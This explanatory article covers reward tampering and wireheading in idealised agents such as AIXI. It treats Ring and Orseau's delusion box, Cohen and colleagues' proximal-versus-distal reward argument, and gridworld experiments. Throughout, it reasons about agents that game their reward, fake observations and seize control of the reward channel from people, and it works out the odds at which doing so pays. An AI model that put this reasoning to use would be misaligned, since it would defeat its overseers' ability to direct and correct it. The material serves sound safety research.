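# Reward tampering and wireheading in universal agents: why an agent that serves people may stop once it controls its reward

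## Universal agents and the reward channel

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces or carries its reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers specify a task by assigning numbers, called rewards, to what happens, and the agent chooses actions to collect the largest total it can. Because the agent's calculations concern the rewards rather than the outcomes the designers want, tampering can increase its total without bringing about those outcomes.

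Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a warehouse. Every evening a supervisor reviews the day's results and, if they are good, presses a button that sends the agent a 1. Otherwise it receives a 0. The agent picks the plan it expects to bring the most 1s over its working life. For years it can get them only by running the deliveries well, so it runs them very well. Then a technician connects the button to a network the agent can reach, and the agent can send itself a 1 every evening whatever happens to the parcels. Its goal and its way of choosing plans are the same as before, but it ran the deliveries well only to get 1s, and it no longer has to do that to get them.

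The reward channel is the whole physical path from the decision about a reward to its arrival at the agent. It consists of the supervisor's judgement, the button, the wiring, and the program that turns a press into a number. An agent seizes the reward channel when it gains enough control over it that people no longer decide the reward. The warehouse agent is temporarily friendly, meaning that it serves people only as long as doing so is its best way to obtain reward.

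The story assumes an agent that can discover the connection, work out its effect and compare using it with its other options. Theorists make this assumption precise with a universal agent, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected value. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

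### The loop and the equation

Hutter's (2003) *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent and an environment that take turns in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. People are part of the environment. Rewards flow only from the environment to the agent because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but the agent also acts on the environment that supplies them.

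AIXI's rule for choosing its action in cycle *k* fits on one line, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that represents one hypothesis about how the environment works. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards the agent has already received, followed by some possible future. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that don't match this history.

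The term 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> is the weight of a surviving program, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so this simplicity prior gives more weight to short programs, which represent simple environments. Suppose only a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program survive. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%.

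The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last one that counts, cycle *m*. The sums over *o* and *r* use the weights to average that total over everything the agent might perceive, giving its expected value. The maximisations pick the best action now, assuming the agent will also pick the best action in every later cycle. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next.

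Suppose also that a single choice between actions A and B determines the total reward. Under the 10-bit program, A brings a reward of 10 and B brings 0; under the 12-bit program, A brings 0 and B brings 50. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for A and 0.2 × 50 = 10 for B. AIXI therefore takes B, although it considers the 12-bit program only a quarter as likely as the 10-bit one. A fairly improbable hypothesis can decide the action if the reward at stake is large enough. This matters when the hypothesis is that some action would give the agent control of the button.

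AIXI's equation has no term for what the rewards are about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. AIXI sums observed rewards. The programs it considers include theories of where those rewards come from, such as supervisors and buttons, but these theories affect its choice only through the observations and rewards they predict.

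The simplicity prior depends on the choice of universal machine *U*, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, so the choice often stops mattering over a long enough history. Early on it can matter a great deal. If the first program took 14 bits in a different language and the second still took 12, odds of 4 to 1 would become odds of 1 to 4. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. A claim that "AIXI would do such-and-such" therefore assumes that the choice of machine was reasonable or that the agent has seen plenty of data.

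### The horizon

The agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts rewards. The last cycle *m* in the equation sets the horizon, and Hutter calls this the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. One can set *m* to the agent's lifetime if it is known, or otherwise shrink later rewards by a constant factor per cycle, as if the agent had a fixed chance of surviving each one. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 cycles. Another scheme lets the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age, and Hutter remarks that people of age *k* seldom plan for more than about the next *k* years.

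An agent with an infinite horizon may postpone its reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that earns 100 days off for ten consecutive days of work and 400 for twenty, and gets reward only on its days off. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for the first 10 and rest for the remaining 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days of rest would give it about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the optimal stretch of work. With no last day, postponing the holiday always looks better, so the agent never takes it and gets no reward.

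The finite version is the relevant one for tampering. A maximiser with a long horizon will accept a period of low reward to get a much larger total later, and gaining control of a guarded reward channel could easily involve that trade-off. An agent that counts only the next few cycles has little reason to make it.

### Why theorists reason with an agent nobody can build

AIXI is incomputable because its formula ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the required output. At best, a machine could approximate the answer more and more closely, with no way to determine when it was correct. Hutter constructed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, that does at least as well as any agent limited to programs of length *l* and computing time *t* per cycle, but its own computing time grows as *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Hutter reports that a much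 cruder approximation learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, defends the theory of universal agents as an upper limit. One can estimate what very capable systems will be like by extrapolating from present ones or by working down from the best possible agent, AIXI. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which limits what an engine can achieve but doesn't explain how to build one. AIXI is best only in the sense that no agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Many agents could do better in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues, for example, that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated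 by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads.

The idealisation is useful for studying tampering because it rules out incompetence as an explanation. If a well-informed AIXI would leave its task to go after the reward button, the cause isn't a failure to learn or plan, and making the agent more intelligent won't help. We would still need evidence about limited systems to know whether they come close to this kind of maximisation.

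### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 report by James Olds and Peter Milner that rats would work to have an electric current delivered to their own brains. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received stimulation. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it did so energetically and persistently. X-ray images suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area.

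In Everitt and colleagues' retelling, the rats forgot to eat and sleep. *Dopamine and Beyond* makes the more careful claim that a rat will choose stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that draws many of its fibres from the septal area, over food and water. Researchers first thought the stimulation produced pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward* describes later observations that suggest a different explanation, since the same stimulation makes animals explore and sniff more and work harder for other rewards. The analogy with AI doesn't require pleasure, only a signal that normally accompanies useful things, a way to produce the signal without them, and behaviour guided by the signal.

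Reward hacking is any case in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* mentions a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal. Its reward channel works as designed, but the designers measured the wrong thing. Exploiting a loophole in a game's score is usually the same sort of case, but it can also involve changing the process that computes the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent that collected the same coin over and over would be exploiting the scoring rules, whereas one that used the bug to write a number straight into the score would be changing that process, even though it had used only the game controls.

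That second use of the bug is reward tampering, and so is opening the file where a training program stores the score and typing in a higher number. Wireheading is an even narrower term for getting high reward by tampering instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An agent that edits the score file and stops playing is wireheading, but one that edits the file to correct a recording error and keeps playing is only tampering. Many writers, however, call any manipulation of the measurement wireheading, including Africa and Ting (2026) in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*.

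Their experiment shows why it helps to distinguish the terms. They trained two small language models to answer questions and then grade their own answers, with the grade serving as the reward. One model largely gave up on its summarising task. Its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The other model also inflated its grades but kept doing its arithmetic task, reaching an accuracy of 0.75. Neither model had any obstacle to get past, because the experimenters had connected the grade to the reward.

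Tampering is hardest to identify when the agent can flatter a human judge. A person who decides the reward is part of the reward channel, so an agent that wins higher marks by praising the judge seems to be tampering. But a clear explanation of good work also changes the judge's mind and raises the mark. Everitt and colleagues have a test that helps here, although they frame it for the program that computes a reward. People who set up a reward process assume that certain conditions will hold, and the agent tampers when it makes one of them fail. A supervisor assumes that her marks follow the quality of the work, so flattery counts as tampering and a clear explanation doesn't. The test won't settle every case, because people rarely write down what they assumed. Everitt and colleagues also cautiously repeat a suspicion that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes".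 If they do, and if their task is to serve useful content, they already tamper by this test.

### Does the incentive exist?

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Africa and Ting prove that tampering meets this definition under weak assumptions. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a tampering action is available in every situation and always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most some smaller number *r* on average. Then the agent loses at least 1 − *r* on average in every cycle of honest work, so tampering is the better choice however much it discounts future rewards. If *r* = 0.9, the loss may be only 0.1 per cycle, but a strict maximiser still has no reason to accept it.

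The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Real reward channels have guards, attempts to control them can fail, and people can switch off an agent they have caught. These factors affect when, if at all, an agent would stop serving people and try to take control of its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, nonetheless review the arguments and conclude that AIXI and agents like it would seek power, including power over people, to intervene in the provision of their own reward.

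In 2003 Hutter had warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. With no humans to manipulate, he thought, AIXI might hack into the reward feedback directly, but would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. In 2012 he still answered "likely no", but cited contrary work by Ring and Orseau. The comparison with drugs holds only if tampering damages the agent or shortens its life. An agent that takes over the reward button and also protects its power supply avoids the harm that was supposed to deter it, and a long horizon gives it a reason to do both.

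### An agent outside its world

The idea of death fits AIXI poorly, because AIXI's definition places it outside the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He perceives the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

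Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that her body, code and memory are part of the world she acts on. She has no clear boundary between her inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and she can study and alter herself. Any robot or computer program that people build is in the same position.

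AIXI also resembles Alexei for a mathematical reason. Its hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and credit Meulemans and colleagues with a 2025 extension to embedded agents that can reason about one another.

The boundary offers limited protection because the supervisor, the button and the wire all lie on the environment's side of it. AIXI can therefore consider programs in which its actions change the reward it receives, so the warehouse argument applies even to an agent entirely outside its world. AIXI cannot represent an action that alters or ends its own calculation. It can only expect a run of zero rewards, and experience does little to correct this. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stops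 for good, with no chance to learn from the mistake.

An embedded agent's reward also exists as a physical state in its own hardware, so the reward channel is open to interference even inside the agent. Ring and Orseau call the usual separation of agent and environment a strong and unrealistic assumption. They relax it in two steps. They first give the agent an imagined device, the delusion box, that lets it control its own inputs, and then place its code where the environment can read and rewrite it.

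## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In Ring and Orseau's model, everything outside the agent forms the global environment, which has two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which in the warehouse means the shelves, the vans, the parcels and the supervisor. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent. It is a function *d* that takes each observation coming from the inner environment and returns the observation the agent actually gets:

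$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here *o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* is the observation the inner environment sends in cycle *t*, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is the observation the agent receives. The reward is part of the observation, so the box can change the reward too.

The agent chooses the function, since each of its actions includes a program for the box to run as well as an ordinary action, such as sending out a van, to which the inner environment reacts. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The warehouse agent could instead give it a very short program that leaves the camera images alone and sets the reward to 1. It could still direct the vans and watch them on camera, but its reward would no longer depend on them. The inner environment has no access to the program, so the supervisor can't find it by inspecting the box.

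The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts. It has to learn this, just as it learns about roads and parcels. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward, and they think an intelligent agent would probably find one.

### Four agents in front of the box

Ring and Orseau give the box to four universal agents. The agents differ in their horizons and in their utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of actions and observations.

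| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

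The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but it judges success by its observations. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay. Suppose it needs ten actions to reach the goal honestly, while the box could display a convincing sequence of observations in three cycles. Honest success is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1024, and faked success is worth 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8. The agent therefore prefers the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/128, or just under 1%. The argument would give the agent no reason to cheat if the honest route were as short as the fake one, but few goals worth building a machine for can be reached that quickly.

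The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to avoid mistakes. The kind of predictor Ring and Orseau have in mind makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> *p* errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability *p*. If the true environment has a prior of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, the agent might make about 1,000 errors while learning it. Environments that contain a delusion box are much more probable as a group. If their combined prior is 2<sup>−10</sup>, the agent needs only about 10 errors to become convinced that it is in one of them. It can then program the box to output an endless string of zeros and avoid the other 990 or so errors.

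These two agents have to replace their observations of the world to succeed, so they can no longer see it. The reward agent overwrites only its reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it also keeps its ability to reason. This matters once the environment can alter the agent's code, because they argue that the reward agent then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive.

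### How sure the reward agent has to be

The reward agent needs some confidence that the box exists before it gives up honest work. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects per cycle if the box exists but goes unused. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per cycle when the box is real and at least 0 when it isn't, so the attempt is worth at least *P*. If it works honestly, it gets *r* when the box is real. When there is no box it might do better, but it can't get more than 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent must prefer the box as soon as

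$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time its belief passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For an agent that earns 0.9, the figure is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

So an agent that already receives high rewards may need more evidence that the box exists, but not much more. A belief of 0.67 means odds of 2 to 1 that the box exists, and a belief of 0.91 means odds of 10 to 1. A single observation that is five times as likely if the box exists as if it doesn't would raise the agent's belief from 0.67 to 0.91. At an average reward of 0.99, the odds have to reach 100 to 1. Only a perfect reward of 1 in every cycle would remove the incentive, and a supervisor who gives that reward regardless of the results no longer gives the agent any information about its work.

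The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and the agent could easily switch sooner. The derivation assumes that honest work yields the maximum reward if there is no box and that a failed attempt to use one yields nothing. If honest work instead yields 0.9 whether or not there is a box, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the agent's belief that there is a box is above 0.9. The two-part action also seems to let the agent send a program to the box while it continues its deliveries. If so, and since nobody in this model switches the agent off for trying, a failed attempt loses no reward and any belief above zero is enough.

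### Agents that never find the box

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They also make a large assumption in a footnote: the agent has already explored its environment and believes in the box as strongly as the argument requires. We can use the threshold to predict what a convinced agent would do, but we need some other reason to expect the agent to become convinced.

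Ring and Orseau expected that their learning agents, like AIXI, would eventually behave like agents that know the true environment from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a strong version of this conjecture about AIXI is false, because with some priors AIXI never converges on the best behaviour.

Over time, AIXI learns to correctly predict the value of the actions it takes, but not, in general, the value of actions it avoids. If it starts with a strong enough belief that an action is disastrous, it won't take that action, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief.

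Jan Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, and construct a "dogmatic prior" around it. The prior gives a large weight to a "hell" hypothesis, under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Suppose the hell hypothesis gets ten times the weight of the agent's ordinary beliefs. Both make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so no observation can change the ratio. Even if deviating would earn the maximum reward of 1 under the ordinary beliefs, its expected reward is only 1/11, about 0.09. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from the policy will therefore keep following it.

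If the policy were "run the deliveries and leave the box alone", the agent wouldn't use the connection, even if it watched the technician install it and understood exactly what it does. To use this as a safety measure, the designers would need to write a program in advance that specifies the right behaviour for every situation. If they could do that, they could run the program instead of AIXI. The same construction also works for useless policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any loop that gives a little reward, and describes a case where AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

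Leike and Hutter designed these priors to make AIXI fail. Their proof shows that not every version of AIXI would discover a delusion box, but it doesn't show how often a version with a more ordinary prior would miss one. Two known remedies for poor exploration would make a miss less likely.

One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Another, BayesExp, adds a burst of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn enough from it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter report in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that both do as well as possible on average in the long run, whereas AIXI in general does not. But if an agent that uses Thompson sampling gives a 5% probability to hypotheses that include a delusion box, it will act as if it had one in about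 one period out of twenty. If the box is real, the agent will soon find out. Fixing AIXI's failure to explore therefore makes Ring and Orseau's assumption more plausible.

Thorough exploration can be dangerous because some actions can't be undone. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, 2020) proposes an agent called Mentee that learns with a mentor's help and explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In a simple simulated environment where mistakes could be permanent, Mentee did better than both its rather weak mentor and existing agents that explore enough to be optimal in the long run.

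### The knowledge-seeking agent

The fourth agent starts with a large set of weighted hypotheses and tries to minimize the total weight of those that remain at a fixed time in the future. It gains nothing from a box that it has programmed itself. If it programs the box to show only zeros, every hypothesis that includes the box predicts those zeros, so the agent can't eliminate any of them. To learn which is true, it has to let observations from the inner environment through.

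In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking. He also described a tempting but mistaken version of the goal, in which the agent tries to be able to predict every possible future. Such an agent could make its predictions perfect by jumping into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does, an outcome the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value.

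Ring and Orseau's argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They say that it won't use the box "consistently", which would still allow it to try the box out of curiosity.

The 2011 agent handles noise badly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved that an agent of this type explores optimally in the long run in deterministic worlds, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. In such a world, anything that surprises the agent teaches it something. In a world with real randomness, the agent may treat noise as information and, in Orseau's example, stare at a detuned television forever. He accepted that one could call this self-delusion. A delusion box with access to a source of random numbers would presumably attract the agent in the same way.

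Suppose the agent can either pull a lever or watch a screen. It believes the lever has an even chance of turning on a lamp, and it knows the screen shows one of 256 patterns at random. If it pulls the lever, either outcome has a probability of 1/2 and so carries 1 bit of surprise. If it watches the screen, each pattern has a probability of 1/256 and carries 8 bits. An agent that maximises surprise watches the screen, and it will do so again in the next cycle because the next pattern is just as unpredictable.

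Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Its utility is now the drop in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

$$\text{information gain} = \text{uncertainty before the observation} - \text{uncertainty after it}$$

The lever still gives the agent 1 bit, because it settles a question with two equally likely answers. The agent gets 0 bits from the screen, since its hypotheses all predict the same random patterns and none becomes more or less likely. Orseau and colleagues show that the new agent, KL-KSA, doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI can fail to do. The repair wasn't necessary for deterministic computable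 worlds, where *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) lists both versions as optimal in the long run.

The same distinction appears in agents that learn by training. Tinker (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, compared simulated agents with different kinds of curiosity. "Curiosity traps" held back the agents that earned a bonus for prediction errors, while those that earned a bonus for changes in their internal model of the world resisted the traps.

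Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building an artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. But they intended only for it to learn. Orseau describes the agent as completely autonomous and in no need of a teacher, so people have no reward with which to direct it. In the warehouse, it would have no reason to deliver a parcel by a route it already knew. It might learn more by sending the parcel somewhere absurd, or by finding out how the supervisor reacts to a fire. Avoiding traps protects the agent's own access to information, but doesn't protect other people from being hurt in its experiments. Because the agent doesn't care about reward, it is safe from the delusion box, but it also has no reason to serve people, even temporarily.

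### Experiments in small grids

A program can imitate AIXI in a world small enough to enumerate. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a set of such programs that run in a web browser. The standard world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. One tile holds a dispenser that has a 75% chance of giving the agent 100 points in each cycle the agent spends there, and the agent loses a point for each step. In the simpler version, the agent knows the maze but not the location of the dispenser, so it has 100 hypotheses to weigh. It plans by simulating possible futures, usually 600 futures of six steps each.

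One of the demonstrations adds a blue tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. The agent searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile comes within its six-step planning range. Then it heads straight for the tile, and afterwards it has no preference among its actions. Ring and Orseau's agent can't get more than 1 per cycle, so it needs substantial confidence in the box. With a reward of 10<sup>16</sup> per cycle, a one in a hundred trillion chance that the tile works would be enough to beat the dispenser's average of 75. Aslanides remarks that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational thing for such an agent to do, and the demonstration is best taken as an illustration of that.

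In one run with a version of the dogmatic prior, the agent believed that the tiles next to it were probably traps that would make it lose 5 points per cycle forever. It lost 1 point per cycle by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole simulation, although the maze contained no traps. In another run, Aslanides put a source of random observations beside the starting point. Two agents that seek surprise stopped exploring to watch it, while the agent with the 2013 repair ignored it.

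The repaired agent also explored best in the ordinary maze. When the agents had to learn the layout as well, it visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles in 200 cycles, over 50 runs, while the two surprise-seekers visited 86.9% and 72.7%. When the surprise-seekers already knew the layout, they tended to stop at the dispenser, because its irregular rewards were the only noise left once they had found it. They therefore collected more reward than the agent trying to maximise reward. Aslanides considered a bug or a quirk of the planning method as explanations, found neither convincing, and left the result as an open problem.

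Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the software to test other ways of tampering. They used grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 and four versions of the blue tile. The original version replaced the reward signal itself. A second changed the function that computes the reward, so that every state earned the maximum. The other two changed what the agent saw. One replaced its observations with images of gold on every side, and the other altered the process that produces observations so that every location appeared to contain gold.

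Majha and colleagues predicted the results from causal diagrams. An agent has a reason to falsify its observations if its reward is calculated from them, but not if its reward depends directly on the state of the world. As predicted, the simulated agents went for the tile in all four versions. The goal-seeking agent has the same problem, and Bill Hibbard proposed solving it by defining the reward over the agent's model of the outside world.

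Like Ring and Orseau, the experimenters assumed the agent already knew about the short cut, since it knew the whole map apart from the dispenser. The agents differed in their ability to plan. Those with little computing power sometimes failed to use the short cut, and those with a long enough planning range took it consistently. A test with a short planning range may therefore fail to distinguish an agent that would tamper if it could plan further ahead from one that wouldn't.

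## Can an agent learn that reward stands for something else?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would find a shortcut like the delusion box without knowing about it in advance. People send a reward to tell the agent that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what it is. One possible answer is that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute this answer.

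### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, using a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining one removes the problem of measuring what people want, so if the agent still goes wrong, a bad measure isn't the cause.

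Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, which depends on the state of the world. Under the proximal hypothesis, the reward equals the number the camera sees. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, because nothing else raises the number on the box, whereas an agent convinced of the proximal hypothesis only has to control what is in front of the lens. The names come from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a thought can be about a tree rather than about the light travelling from the tree to the eye.

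The two hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera:

| Situation | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box shows 0.6 and the view is clear | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The world improves, the box shows 0.7 and the view is clear | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The box shows 0.7, but a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the view | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

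Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the distal hypothesis. Ten years of clear views leave the odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predicted every reward equally well. Then the agent holds up the paper and receives a 1. If it thinks an unrelated fault had a one in a thousand chance of producing that 1, the odds shift by a factor of 1,000, to about 10 to 1 in favour of the proximal hypothesis. An accident, such as a technician leaving a test card in front of the lens, could teach it the same thing.

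When the podcast's hosts asked where the reward was really coming from, Cohen answered that both hypotheses are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the signal. Once it does, the proximal hypothesis predicts the reward correctly, so an agent that adopts it is not mistaken about the rewards it will receive. The agent could then discover that changing the signal in the wire behind the camera also works. That would refute the hypothesis about the camera, but the hypothesis that replaced it would be about a point even closer to the agent.

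### Six assumptions

The argument that an advanced agent would carry out such a test, and then act on the result, rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of a test against the value of the result.
3. It isn't so biased towards the distal hypothesis from the start that it dismisses the proximal one.
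4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the test. The other two are needed to conclude that the agent could seize the reward channel and keep it.

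AIXI meets the assumption about forming hypotheses because it considers every computable one. Genewein and colleagues describe it as initially very uncertain about how its environment works and what gets rewarded. Cohen argues that agents someone might build would also meet the assumption, because their tasks would require it. For example, to do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent would have to spend the first few plays of each game guessing what raises the score and checking its guesses. Cohen thinks much economically valuable work is similar.

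An agent that is good at this should also think of the proximal hypothesis, since people can. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the camera to see what happens.

The video games are good evidence that a general agent needs to investigate where success comes from. Cohen accepts that an agent trained for a narrow task may not need to, and a familiar game may leave only one plausible guess about the source. An agent can also understand a source of reward without wanting the reward, and whether trained systems want theirs is a separate dispute.

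### When a test is worth its cost

A rational planner may test a hypothesis that it considers unlikely. As an illustration with invented numbers, take an agent that earns a reward of 0.8 per step by honest work and counts the next 1,000 steps. If the proximal hypothesis is true, tampering raises the reward to 1 for all 1,000 steps, a gain of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the distal hypothesis is true, the test fails and costs the agent one step's reward, 0.8, after which it removes the paper and goes back to work. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis. Testing pays when

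$$200p > 0.8(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{0.8}{200.8} \approx 0.4\%$$

Ring and Orseau's formula would give this agent a threshold of 1/1.2, or about 83%. Their threshold differs because they compare using the box in every cycle with never using it, and a failed attempt may then earn nothing. Here the agent can give up after one step, so it risks very little reward to find out whether it could get much more.

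The threshold depends heavily on the horizon. With five steps left, a successful test gains 1 and a failed one still loses 0.8, so *p* has to exceed 44%. With a million steps left, a *p* of four in a million is enough. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. That agent shouldn't run a test. At the rewards in the illustration, a test would be worthwhile only if the agent's horizon were longer than 4 billion steps.

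AIXI automatically weighs tests in this way because its formula lets later actions depend on what earlier ones reveal, but not all agents necessarily do. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had designed an agent that doesn't satisfy the assumption of rational planning, and that it might be safe for this reason. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally, unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

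### A prior that favours the distal hypothesis

One objection is that an agent might give the proximal hypothesis a probability far below 0.4% (odds of about 250 to 1 against). AIXI's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so we can calculate how much longer the proximal program would have to be to rule out the test. If these are the only two hypotheses, a proximal program 7 bits longer than the distal one starts at 128 to 1 against, and the test is still worth running. At 8 bits longer, it starts at 256 to 1 against, and the test is narrowly not worth running.

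A longer horizon makes up for little of this difference, because each doubling compensates for only one more bit. If the proximal program were 100 bits longer, the agent in the illustration would need a horizon of about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

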